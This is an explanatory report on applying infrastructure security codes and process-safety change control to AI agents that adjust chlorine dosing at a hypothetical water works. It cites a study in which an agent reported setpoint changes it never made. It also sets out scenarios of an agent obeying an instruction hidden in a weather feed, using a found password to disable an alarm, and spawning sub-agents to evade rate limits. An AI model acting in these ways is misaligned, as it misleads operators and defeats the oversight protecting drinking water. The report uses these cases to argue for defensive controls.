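# Critical infrastructure security codes and AI agents in operational systems

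## Operational technology, AI agents and security codes

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes such as pumping water, switching power lines or dosing chemicals. Power stations, water works and railways all run on it. Because so many people depend on those services, governments and standards bodies have written security codes for the companies that operate them. "Security code" here loosely means any law, standard or official framework for securing infrastructure operators' systems, whether it is backed by fines or only advisory.

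These codes were developed for machinery that behaves the same way until an engineer alters it. Operators have begun to try out AI agents, software that uses an AI model to choose actions towards a goal and carries them out through tools or control interfaces. An agent's behaviour can change when a supplier replaces the model, an engineer rewords the instructions, or the agent's memory fills up. It is therefore unclear whether the codes still work for systems that include agents.

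### The control loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. In chlorine dosing at a water works, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value (say 0.5 milligrams per litre), and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the dosing pump, which speeds up or slows down. The chlorine level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, each cycle of such a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

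A supervisory system sits above the controller. When the equipment is spread over many sites, this is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from each site at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send back new setpoints. The human operator works at its screens, most of the time changing setpoints and leaving the rest to the controller. A control loop can also do this, with an outer loop providing the setpoint for an inner one. An AI agent with permission to write setpoints would be in the same position as the operator or the outer loop.

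Engineers describe this layering with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The levels below follow joint guidance on AI in OT from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The last column adds the chlorine example.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the chlorine loop |
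|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The controller that sets the pump's speed |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The screen where the operator changes the setpoint |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data historians, site-wide operations software | Stored readings, maintenance planning |
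| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Reports, purchasing, email |

According to the two agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Running an LLM at those higher levels is reassuring only as long as data flows one way, out of the plant. For safety, the lowest level an agent can write to matters more than the level where its software runs. An agent on an office server at level 4 can still control the dosing if someone lets it write setpoints at level 2.

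Some hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system as a further layer outside the control loop. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Traditionally, engineers kept it physically separate from the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, which is convenient but means an operator has to check the separation.

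### Why plants change slowly

A plant may not be able to restart a misbehaving computer or install a security update immediately, as an office usually would. Many industrial processes run continuously, and operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant need to test an update thoroughly before installing it, and the system may need to be revalidated afterwards. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, so some plants run operating systems that their makers no longer support.

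OT also has different priorities from office security, which focuses first on the confidentiality and integrity of data. In OT, human safety comes first and the process itself second, and even a momentary loss of control may be unacceptable. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A password prompt is good practice in an office, but on an operator's console it could delay someone trying to shut a valve in an emergency. Failures can also spread from one system to another. In one NIST example, a disrupted communications link takes a large generator offline, the imbalance spreads across the grid, and the blackout reaches water treatment and pipelines.

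Plants rarely change, for good reason, and people who work in them tend to treat an unexpected change as a fault or an attack. Some controllers have a physical key switch, which NIST advises operators to leave in the "Run" position except while reprogramming the device.

### What an AI agent is

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, breaks an LLM-based agent into parts. The model interprets the situation and picks the next step. Tools are the programs and interfaces the agent uses to act, for instance to query a database or send a command to a SCADA server. Memory holds information from earlier steps or days. Permissions determine which tools, data and systems the agent may access. The agent also has external data sources, a planning process and a goal, which can be as loose as "minimise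 downtime for this server". Some agents can also create sub-agents and give them part of the task.

Each part can change without the others. For example, an operator could connect one new tool and get a very different agent without changing the model.

CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI agents broadly enough to include any software that uses machine learning to process data, make decisions and start actions of its own, so an agent need not contain a language model. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a small research example, an agent trained on 14 days of OT network traffic that reads six packet counts and then decides whether to reboot a live process. NIST considers restarting equipment in a plant to be a usually unacceptable response.

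Three kinds of automation are easy to confuse, and the codes bear on them differently.

A fixed automatic controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. A common version computes its command, such as a pump's speed, as u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt, where e is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, and Kp and Ki are numbers the engineer tuned. The integral adds up past errors, so the command depends on them as well as on the current error. The controller is still fixed because the rule for using those errors never changes, and anyone with Kp, Ki, the setpoint and the readings can calculate the pump's speed by hand.

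A learned controller with frozen parameters follows a rule derived from data. Training may set thousands or millions of parameters, which the developer then locks. Some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models of this kind for tasks such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads. An engineer can test the model and confirm that its file has not changed, but cannot tell from reading the file what the model will do in conditions missing from the training data. Even an unaltered model can become less accurate if the raw water or the pumps change, a problem known as model drift.

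An adaptive agent can behave differently after approval because it keeps learning, accumulates memory, or receives new prompts or tools, or because the supplier replaces its model. An LLM agent is usually adaptive even when its model is frozen, since the text it reads and remembers affects what it does. Developers also tend to build randomness into LLM outputs, so the same input can produce different answers.

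### Two assumptions behind the codes

The first assumption is that security applies to listed assets with known owners and functions. Operators can't patch, monitor or isolate a device they have forgotten about. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, therefore asks them to inspect the site in person, survey the network and record what they find in an asset inventory. It marks 14 fields as high priority, including each asset's role, criticality, communication protocols and user accounts. Operators can then check every product against public catalogues of known flaws and group equipment that needs the same protection. CISA wants them to update the inventory whenever they add or remove a device, even in an emergency. These measures mainly guard against neglect, such as an old modem left connected or a server that everyone thought was someone else's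 responsibility.

Many organisations lack an asset inventory even before they deploy AI agents. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a 2025 Ponemon Institute survey of 620 IT and security practitioners, in which only 42% said their organisation's security programme included one. Not all respondents were OT operators, so the figure is at best a rough guide to plants.

An agent would formally fit on the asset list, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) counts software and digital services as assets alongside physical equipment in its guidance for OT organisations. Its function and owner would be harder to record. A dosing controller has one function, whereas an agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow. The owner could be the plant that wrote the prompt, the integrator that connected the tools or the company that hosts the model. CISA ranks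 the owner and the software version only as medium-priority fields, and its recommended list has no field for a prompt or a memory store.

The second assumption is that a system stays as approved until an authorised person changes it. NIST advises operators to record the approved normal configuration, called the baseline, and to document, test and approve each change before it reaches the plant. In the Missouri Office of Administration's summary of another NIST guide, staff identify and propose a change, review it, analyse its effect on security, test it and approve it before putting it in place. The system is then monitored for changes that skipped those steps. NIST's catalogue of security controls also includes an optional measure, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, under which a system responds automatically to unauthorised changes to the baseline.

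This protects against an engineer's slip, an untested update and a deliberate attack. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that hostile groups have been mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data to learn how plants work. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and so has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the defence makes sense whoever the attacker is. If a plant changes only when someone approves it, any unapproved difference is evidence that something is wrong. NCSC uses the same reasoning when it tells operators to compare their documents with what monitoring tools detect and to find out whether each mismatch was planned.

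An adaptive agent weakens that inference, because a new pattern of commands might come from an intruder or from an agent that has found a better way to save chlorine. The approved files may be identical in both cases. How much this matters depends on which of an agent's acts count as changes, since ordinary operators move setpoints every day without filing a change request.

### Binding and advisory, prescriptive and outcome-based

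A binding code is one that an authority can enforce, for example through fines or orders. Advisory guidance carries no penalty. CISA states that everything in its inventory guide is voluntary, and NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". Guidance can still become enforceable later if a regulator cites it or a customer writes it into a contract.

Security codes also differ in whether their rules are prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the steps to take, such as recording the software version of every controller or getting a signature before each update. An outcome-based rule specifies a result, such as the operator being able to detect unauthorised changes, and leaves the method open. This distinction is separate from whether a code is binding. CISA's inventory guide has tables of specific fields but is not binding, while a law can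 be outcome-based.

Each style has a weakness when applied to agents. An auditor can check a prescriptive rule quickly, but the rule covers only what its drafters had in mind, so a rule about software versions can miss a rewritten prompt. An outcome-based rule covers an agent without amendment, but the operator and regulator must then agree on what evidence is good enough, with little precedent to help them. Advice can also be slow to catch up. NIST published the third revision of its OT guide in September 2023 and opened work on the fourth in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

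### Three possible answers

One view is that the existing codes, which rest on these two assumptions, are enough to govern an agent that may behave differently after approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within established frameworks, using familiar methods such as access control and continuous monitoring. Lee similarly wants operators to apply to AI the testing and validation they have long used for control systems.

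Another view is that the codes need revision. The same six agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for human actors does not always apply well to agents. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT environments. Industry is also pressing for new policy, though often about a different danger. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to US policymakers, largely in response to attackers who use AI.

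The most cautious approach is to keep agents out of process control altogether. The six agencies currently advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to exclude chlorine dosing. Their advice covers LLM-based agents in IT environments, so it leaves open whether a plant could use a small learned controller. For plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They ask operators to limit, rather than ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop. Lee, however, reports that companies are already moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

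The choice between these answers probably depends on whether an operator can set operating limits (an approved range, rate and set of conditions for the agent's actions) that hold even if the agent's behaviour changes. If equipment outside the agent's control enforces these limits, the operator can approve them once and treat much of what the agent does within them as normal operation. If the only safeguard is the agent's past good behaviour, there is a strong case for not letting it control the pumps, because approval gives little assurance about how it will behave next month.

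## What counts as a change when an agent runs a plant

An agent that suggests pump schedules and one that rewrites controller code raise very different problems for a rule such as "authorise every change". The rest of this section uses an imaginary water works, with illustrative figures, to examine which of an agent's acts the rule should cover.

### An agent at a water works

The works treats river water, doses it with chlorine and pumps it to a reservoir that supplies a town. Two ordinary controllers run the fast control loops. One keeps the chlorine in the outgoing water at its setpoint, and the other starts and stops pumps to keep the reservoir level at its setpoint. Every five minutes the agent reads the sensors, the weather forecast and the electricity price, and can then change either setpoint.

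Engineers have approved a chlorine range of 0.40 to 0.70 milligrams per litre, with no single step above 0.05 and no more than 0.10 of total change in an hour. A small program, called the gate here, sits between the agent and the SCADA server and refuses any command outside those limits. The agent's LLM runs on a supplier's computers. The agent also keeps notes from earlier days and has a few tools.

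Researchers have already built most of these pieces, mainly in simulation. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), LLM agents set operating targets for a simulated water network and leave the pumps and valves to a faster trained model, because an LLM can be too slow for real-time control. In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM agent decided when to start the pumps in a simulated city drainage system before a storm. Over ten recorded storms, the agent cut flooding and sewer overflow by 69 to 91% compared with the existing rules based on water level. In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), LLM agents changed setpoints on a real plant that dries and cools air. They brought the temperature or dew point into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

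### Three levels of authority

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the agent's output is to lower the chlorine setpoint from 0.55 to 0.50. The works could give it any of three levels of authority:

- The agent advises. A message appears on the operator's screen, and the operator types in the new value or ignores it.
- The agent acts after human approval. It prepares the command, and the gate holds it until the operator accepts.
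- The agent acts alone within operating limits. It sends the command, and the gate passes it if it is inside the approved range and rate.

The level determines who decides on a change, but not what kind of change it is. Retuning a controller is the same kind of change whether the agent does it or an operator does it on the agent's advice.

At every level, the works should record changes from the gate and the SCADA log, because the agent's account may be wrong. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes in its messages. At least four of the 14 runs included reports of changes that never happened.

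### Where process safety draws the line

Chemical plants had to decide what counts as a change long before AI agents. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates such changes under 29 CFR 1910.119, a binding rule for processes that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (l), in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for managing changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures", and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before a change is made, the procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety information and procedures where the change alters them.

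The rule covers only some water works. OSHA counts a one-ton chlorine container as a covered process, since the threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds. But it has exempted a remote water-treatment plant that used such containers, because no workers were permanently stationed there. An agent that made permanent staff unnecessary could therefore help to exempt a remote plant from the rule. The rule also deals only with chemical releases that endanger workers, not with drinking-water quality or cyber security. Whether or not it applies to a given plant, it is useful here as a detailed method for distinguishing changes from normal operation.

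Paragraph (l) exempts only "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. In OSHA's example, a new gasket that meets the original's specification needs no change review, but one of a different material, composition, shape, size or design does.

The rule makes employers record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. Their operating procedures must cover operating limits, including what happens if the process strays outside them. Under OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, operators need the flexibility to run the process within its established parameters, but any operation outside them requires review and approval through the written procedure. The exemption from change review for ordinary adjustments inside the limits comes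 from this guidance, as the binding text doesn't state it.

A 1998 fire at the Equilon refinery in Washington State shows why the limits have to cover abnormal conditions as well as new equipment. According to *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a storm cut the power and left a large drum partly full of hot, tarry oil. Sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F, against 800°F for a typical full drum, so the supervisor and operators concluded it was safe to open. But the core was still hot, and vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. Nobody had modified the drum, but the process was outside its normal conditions and staff had no written procedure for that state. The CSB advises defining safe limits and training staff to recognise when a deviation should trigger a review.

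An agent could make the same mistake with a stuck chlorine sensor, whose reading may stay inside the approved range while the real concentration is outside it. So the works' limits should include conditions, such as allowing the agent to change the chlorine setpoint only while two independent sensors agree.

### Four kinds of change at the works

| Kind | Example at the works | Status in process-safety practice |
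|---|---|---|
| 1. Setpoint move | Chlorine target from 0.55 to 0.50, inside the approved range | Normal operation |
| 2. Logic edit | New controller program, wider approved range, disabled alarm | A change, with review first |
| 3. Agent edit | New model, reworded prompt, new memory or tool | Difficult: depends on whether a specification exists |
| 4. Access change | New account, new connection, new sub-agent | Difficult: may leave the process untouched |

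**Setpoint moves.** Human operators don't need a change request to move a setpoint, and it would be odd to require one when software makes the same move. This argument depends on something enforcing the limits. Joo and Kim routed every command through a fixed layer of code that checked which setpoint the agent was trying to change, the permitted range, the size of the step and the cumulative change. It refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. This looks worse than it is because the researchers had deliberately not told the agents the limits, but without the layer those commands would have gone to the plant.

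A limit also differs from a goal. In the simulated network of *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), a learned controller could inject chlorine at anything from 0 to 10,000 milligrams per litre at each booster station. Avoiding violations of the chlorine bounds was one of its five objectives, which also included cost and infection risk. That is a reasonable way to train a controller, but a real waterworks would also need a gate that blocks any dose that would violate the bounds, however well it scores on the other four objectives.

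Individually harmless moves could add up to something an engineer should review in two ways. The agent might lower the chlorine setpoint and also keep the reservoir fuller, with each setpoint within its own range, so that water sits longer and loses more of its chlorine before it reaches a tap. Or the agent might settle at 0.40 for months because that is cheapest. OSHA's guidelines list "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among changes in process technology, which is slightly at odds with the freedom they give operators inside the limits. A sensible waterworks would approve combinations of setpoints as well as single ranges, and would alert an engineer if the monthly average drifted.

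**Logic edits** are plainly changes. OSHA's guidelines list "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" (an interlock is a device or program that blocks an unsafe action). OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a training list, adds changes to process conditions or limits. Widening the agent's chlorine range from 0.70 to 0.80 is therefore a logic edit, even though it involves the same number as a setpoint move. An agent that disables a nuisance alarm for an hour has also made a change, because temporary edits count. OSHA warns in its guidelines that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes.

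Raising the agent's level of authority also counts as a change, because someone has to reconfigure the gate and rewrite the operating procedures. If staffing cuts follow, they may be a second change. OSHA (2009) requires change review when an employer cuts the number of people operating a process and the remaining staff may be unable to follow the existing procedures. A plant that lets the agent act alone and then removes the night operator should review both decisions.

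Replacing the agent's model would seem to fall under "computer program revisions" because the agent is a computer program, even though the pumps, controller program and approved range stay the same. One could compare the replacement to a different operator coming on shift, which does not normally start a change review, but it is closer to replacing every operator on every shift overnight. OSHA includes changes in staff experience among the organisational changes that can trigger review.

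The more promising argument is replacement in kind, but that needs a design specification, and it is unclear what that would be for an LLM. Almost any model would meet a specification that only requires a valid setpoint every five minutes. If the specification covers how the agent behaves, someone has to write down that behavior and test it.

The little evidence available suggests that intuition is a poor guide to which edits matter. Tian and colleagues swapped four different LLMs into the same workflow and found no statistically distinguishable difference in flood control. Performance did vary when they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, with a standard deviation of 4.8% of the mean for the steadiest model and more for the others. So a reworded prompt might need at least as much testing as a new model. I would be cautious about the model result because the study covered only ten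 storms, the workflow tightly restricted what each model could do, and total flood volume is a poor measure of rare dangerous commands.

Memory can matter as much. Joo and Kim gave four models a written account of their plant and asked them to diagnose past incidents. Removing the one lesson operators had drawn from an incident lowered the average score on that incident from 0.885 to 0.642, with the models unchanged. New tools can be just as easy to overlook. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes the "skills" of the AI agent OpenClaw as files that provide reusable functions such as querying a database.

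Some edits to an agent's prompt are effectively edits to control logic, made in another file. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), an LLM proposes actions for a water-treatment process, and its prompt contains the alarm thresholds, the permitted actuators and the prohibited actions. The framework also evaluates each proposed strategy, but anyone who edits the prompt can still change the limits given to the model. At the imaginary works, the limits are set in the gate, so a bad prompt can lead to poor decisions within the permitted range but cannot widen it.

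A workable rule would be to treat every new model, prompt or tool as a change unless the plant has a behavioural specification and the new version passes a test against it. The test might replay 200 recorded days, including storms and sensor faults. A version that passed would be something like a replacement in kind, though with less certainty than a new gasket of the same type, since the test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

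**Access changes.** A new account or connection changes who can act on the plant, but a process-safety review could easily miss it because it may leave every pump and setpoint as it was. Suppose the agent creates a sub-agent to monitor the chlorine and gives it a separate login. If the gate counts movement per account, the two together can now move the setpoint by 0.20 in an hour instead of 0.10 without either exceeding its limit.

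CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to approve new connection paths for AI systems, as they would for any new OT system, and to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Sub-agents are harder to classify, because some are little more than a step in a calculation. A sub-agent needs separate approval if it has its own credentials or a connection the agent lacked, but probably not if it only summarises readings the agent already has.

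### What reviewing every adjustment would cost

If the agent makes one adjustment every five minutes, it makes 288 a day. At ten minutes of review each, that takes 48 staff-hours a day, or six eight-hour shifts, with two people reviewing at all times. Even then, each approval would arrive ten minutes after the reading that prompted the adjustment, and the agent would have taken two more readings by then.

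The figure depends on the assumptions. Tian and colleagues' agent checks for new weather warnings every ten minutes and reuses its earlier advice until one arrives, so it makes far fewer new decisions. The works could also cut each review to 30 seconds, which would reduce the total to 2.4 hours a day. But an operator can't check much about water chemistry in 30 seconds, and would probably start accepting suggestions by habit after seeing a few hundred sensible ones.

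Careful human approval of each action is therefore impractical for an agent that adjusts a process this often, though it suits one that acts a few times a day. For frequent adjustments, the works is better off relying on the gate and having its reviewers check the commands that the gate blocks.

Change control may still be workable for logic edits, agent edits and access changes, which are usually much rarer than setpoint moves. If the works makes 40 of these changes a year and two people spend a full eight-hour day on each, that takes 640 staff-hours a year. Reviewing every setpoint move would take as many hours in just over 13 days. Many of the rarer changes would need less time. OSHA's guidelines accept a checklist reviewed by an authorised person where the effect is minor and well understood, and suggest a hazard evaluation for complex or significant changes.

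Memory is the main exception. If the agent writes itself a note after every adjustment, it edits its own memory 288 times a day, or 105,120 times a year, and reviewing each note is as impractical as reviewing each setpoint move. The same goes for sub-agents if it creates one at every cycle. The works could handle both by approving limits in advance. It could let the agent keep a week of readings automatically, but hold any new lesson or instruction until an engineer reviews it in a weekly batch, which would mean 52 reviews a year. Sub-agents could come from an approved template that gives them no credentials of their own.

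## Singapore's 2026 Code of Practice and its voluntary guidance on agents

In mid-2026 Singapore published a binding security code for critical infrastructure and a voluntary guide to securing AI agents. The code does not mention AI, so an operator who wants to run an agent in a waterworks has to work out how to apply the two together.

### What the Code is and whom it binds

The Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure (the Code) applies to owners of critical information infrastructure (CII). CII is Singapore's legal term for computer systems that are needed to deliver an essential service and that the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has designated. Water supply is one of the essential services in the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The discussion below assumes that the Commissioner has designated the control system at the imaginary water works.

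The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) issued the Code on 29 July 2026, and it took effect that day. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure*, section 35A(6) of the Act requires owners to comply with the Code. It replaces the 2022 version, and owners have until 29 July 2027 to meet most of the new obligations. The Commissioner can also give an owner written directions, and ignoring one is an offence. Clause 1.6 allows waivers, which could be very important for an operator with an unusual design.

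The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) presents the update as a response to AI-enabled threats and to advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that stay inside a network for a long time (*Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated*, 2026). CSA reasons that attackers with frontier AI find vulnerabilities faster, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyberthreats*, a Straits Times report by Lee (2026), links one new duty, using a locally developed intrusion detection tool, to the state-sponsored espionage group UNC3886.

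The Code treats AI as something attackers use and has no rules for AI that the operator runs. Its other rules narrow this gap, because an AI agent that controls dosing is also software with an account and a network connection, all of which the Code covers.

Some of the new duties would apply to the agent indirectly. CSA requires boards to keep a documented cyber resilience framework, including risk tolerance and recovery, and to review it at least once a year. A board that lets software set the chlorine level without human approval has made a decision about risk tolerance, and the framework is a natural place to record it. But a yearly review would be too slow on its own if the agent's supplier replaces the model every few months.

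Owners must also attain level 5 of the Cyber Trust Mark, CSA's certification for organisations. CSA extended the mark in 2025 to cover AI and OT security. An assessor may therefore look at the operator's own AI during certification, even though the Code does not cover it.

### The agent against the clauses

The table compares two versions of the agent. In one, the model and all its tools run on a server inside the plant's OT network. In the other, described in the previous section, the model runs on a supplier's computers. The verdicts are interpretations of the clauses, not rulings by the regulator.

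| Group | Main clauses | Agent inside the OT network | Agent hosted by a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.1.1, 12.1.1 | Fits | Fits with interpretation |
| Change | 3.8.1, 5.12.1, 5.12.3, 5.14.4, 5.15.2, 10.3.2, 10.3.5 | Fits with interpretation | Fits only if the vendor fixes the model version |
| Identity and access | 3.7.1, 5.1.3, 5.2.1, 5.3.1, 5.7.2 | Fits with interpretation | Probably blocked |
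| Architecture | 3.9, 10.2.1 | Fits, except for its outside data | Blocked from writing setpoints |
| Behaviour | 6.2.2, 10.2.4 to 10.2.6, 10.3.4, 10.4.3, 10.4.4 | Fits with interpretation | Fits with interpretation, with less evidence |

The Code's definition of a CII asset includes software, so an agent installed in the plant belongs in the asset inventory, as does the gate. It is harder to decide how finely to divide the agent. A single entry reading "dosing agent, version 3" would satisfy a quick audit, but it would not change when someone rewrote the prompt or connected a new tool. The works would do better to list the model, prompt, tools and memory store separately, each with a version and an owner. A prompt or a file of notes is probably not "software" in the ordinary sense, but both help determine how an LLM agent behaves, as software does, which is a good reason to list them even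 if an auditor doesn't require it.

A vendor's model is harder to inventory because the works neither owns it nor has a copy, but the works can still list the connection, the account and the contract. CSA also requires owners to maintain oversight of systems that connect to and communicate with their CII. That description fits a hosted agent well, though overseeing the connection is weaker than having an inventory of the vendor's system.

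The Code requires control over changes to CII. This clearly covers edits to control logic, but it need not cover setpoint changes within approved limits, provided the plant's change procedure specifies those limits.

When an agent runs inside the OT network, a new model or prompt reaches the plant only when somebody installs it, so the works can hold it back until an engineer has tested and approved it. A vendor can replace a hosted model overnight without touching anything at the works, and staff cannot authorise a change they have not heard about. A contract could require the vendor to keep one version running and give notice before withdrawing it. Vendors do retire old models, so the works would still occasionally have to change models on the vendor's timetable.

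Clauses 5.14.4 and 5.15.2 also require security tests after major changes. These tests are useful because a new tool or connection may give an intruder a way in. But they look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so a new model can pass them all and still dose badly on the day after a storm. If the works treats every new model as a major change, it should run both the security tests, which the Code requires, and the replay of recorded days described in the previous section, which is not clearly compulsory.

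**Identity and access.** Giving the agent an account is easy. It should have permission only to read the sensors and write two setpoints. Some interpretation is necessary because a login normally identifies a person who can answer for what happened. The works would have to name that person, probably the engineer responsible for dosing, and stop the agent from sharing its credentials with sub-agents. If an account needs a second factor, such as a code from a phone, either a person would have to open each session or the works would need a machine equivalent.

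Clause 5.1.3 is the serious obstacle for a hosted agent, because it requires outside parties to be supervised and on site. If the vendor's staff can alter the model from abroad, they can change what the plant's commands will be next week, which a pump maker cannot do after delivery. This weakens the argument that the agent is the works' own tool and that the vendor is no more a party to the dosing than a pump maker is. If the vendor counts as an outside party, a model in a distant data centre does not meet the on-site requirement, however thoroughly its actions are logged.

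An agent inside the OT network mostly avoids the problem, because the vendor's engineer would install each new version on site while a member of staff watched, much as contractors update controllers today.

Clause 10.2.1 provides for a one-way flow of data out of the OT network. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a device that physically allows signals to travel in only one direction. Sensor readings can pass to the enterprise network, where staff may analyse them with any AI. Data cannot flow back, so an agent on the enterprise network cannot write a setpoint.

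This blocks the hosted agent more firmly than the access clauses do, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about the model, how well the agent behaves or how often the vendor changes it. The hosted agent could still show suggestions on an office screen, but an operator would have to walk to the control room and type them in. Someone could reasonably do that once an hour, but not every five minutes.

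Moving the agent inside the OT network solves the problem of writing setpoints but creates a smaller one, because a strict one-way flow also blocks the weather forecast and electricity price that the agent reads from outside. An operator at the works could enter the day's prices and expected rainfall each morning, which takes a few minutes and also puts a person between the internet and the agent. However, the agent couldn't then react to a forecast that changed at noon. Running inside the OT network would also require a model small enough for the plant's own hardware, which rules out many of the most capable ones.

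An operator who finds these costs too high could ask for a waiver under clause 1.6. The best argument would presumably be that the gate accepts only two numbers, each within a narrow range, so an intruder who took over the vendor's systems could do little through it. That claim needs checking, because a hostile agent at the works could lower the chlorine setpoint from 0.55 to 0.40 milligrams per litre in about an hour without breaking a limit. This would be tolerable only if 0.40 is safe for the water at the far end of the town. The return path would also add a risk, since a connection built to carry setpoints could have flaws that let other traffic through.

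The last group, behaviour, concerns what operators can detect once everything is running. CSA will work with owners to deploy threat detection systems across their network segments. A network monitoring tool would register the agent's command to lower the chlorine as a valid message from a valid account. If the works trains its alarms on a month of the agent's behaviour, they may go off whenever a new prompt makes the agent act differently, and staff will learn to ignore them.

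The gate's limits would make a better baseline. The agent may write to two setpoints, from one account, at most once every five minutes, within the approved range and rate. These limits stay the same when the model changes, so any departure from them is worth investigating. This baseline would miss poor choices within the limits, so the works would need a separate check, such as an independent chlorine sensor near the customers' taps. A hosted agent also leaves less to examine afterwards, because the works can log what it sent and received but must rely on the vendor to say which model was running and what instructions the vendor had added.

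### Who answers for a vendor's computers

The Act has a separate scheme for essential services that depend on computer systems owned by someone else. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026) records that the government adopted regulations on "third-party-owned" CII on 6 July 2026 and brought them into force a week later. The provider of the essential service stays responsible for the cybersecurity of the system and has to obtain binding commitments from its owner.

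This would cover the vendor's computers only if the Commissioner brought them into the scheme, and the test is roughly whether the service needs them in order to keep running. The computers at the agent's vendor probably don't meet that test. If they fail, the two ordinary controllers keep holding the last setpoints, and the town still gets water. That could change as the works comes to depend on the agent. If the works dismissed its night operators and let its manual procedures lapse, it would find it harder to argue that the agent was optional.

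CSA has also been preparing a second code, for CII systems hosted on the cloud, and has written companion guides to it with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Updates on Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* reports that CSA planned to release the code in the later part of 2026. Few of its rules might apply to a plant that keeps its control system on site and only consults a model in the cloud, even though the plant could face most of the risks of cloud hosting.

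### When an agent's mistake is not an incident

Suppose the chlorine sensors drift and the agent, reading them correctly, lowers the setpoint too far, so people in the town drink under-treated water for a day. Under Singapore's Act, this probably isn't a cyber incident, even though a computer caused it.

The Act defines a cybersecurity incident as an act or activity "without lawful authority" on or through a computer that harms the cybersecurity of that computer or another one. The agent had authority, because the works gave it an account and permission to move that setpoint. A second difficulty is that the Act defines cybersecurity as a state of protection from unauthorised access or attack. Neither occurred here, and the computers worked as designed throughout.

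Three variations show how much depends on the cause:

- An outsider hides an instruction in the weather feed, and the agent obeys it and lowers the chlorine. The outsider acted without authority through a computer, so this is very likely an incident, although the command that reached the pump is identical.
- The agent finds an engineer's password in a file and uses it to switch off an alarm. The works never gave it that permission. But the agent is the works' own software running on the works' own machines, and the definition seems to have people in mind. This one could go either way.
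- The vendor releases a faulty model, and the agent starts to dose erratically. If the contract allowed the vendor to update the model, the vendor had authority, and the case looks like the plain mistake.

Regulations made under the Act in 2018 give an owner two hours to report certain incidents after becoming aware of them. By then, staff at the works may well not know whether the cause was a poisoned forecast or a bad decision by the agent. It is prudent to report first and work out the cause later. However, an owner who reads the definition narrowly could decide that the agent erred and not report to CSA. Drinking-water rules might still require a report, but it would go to people who are concerned with the water and may not ask which model was running.

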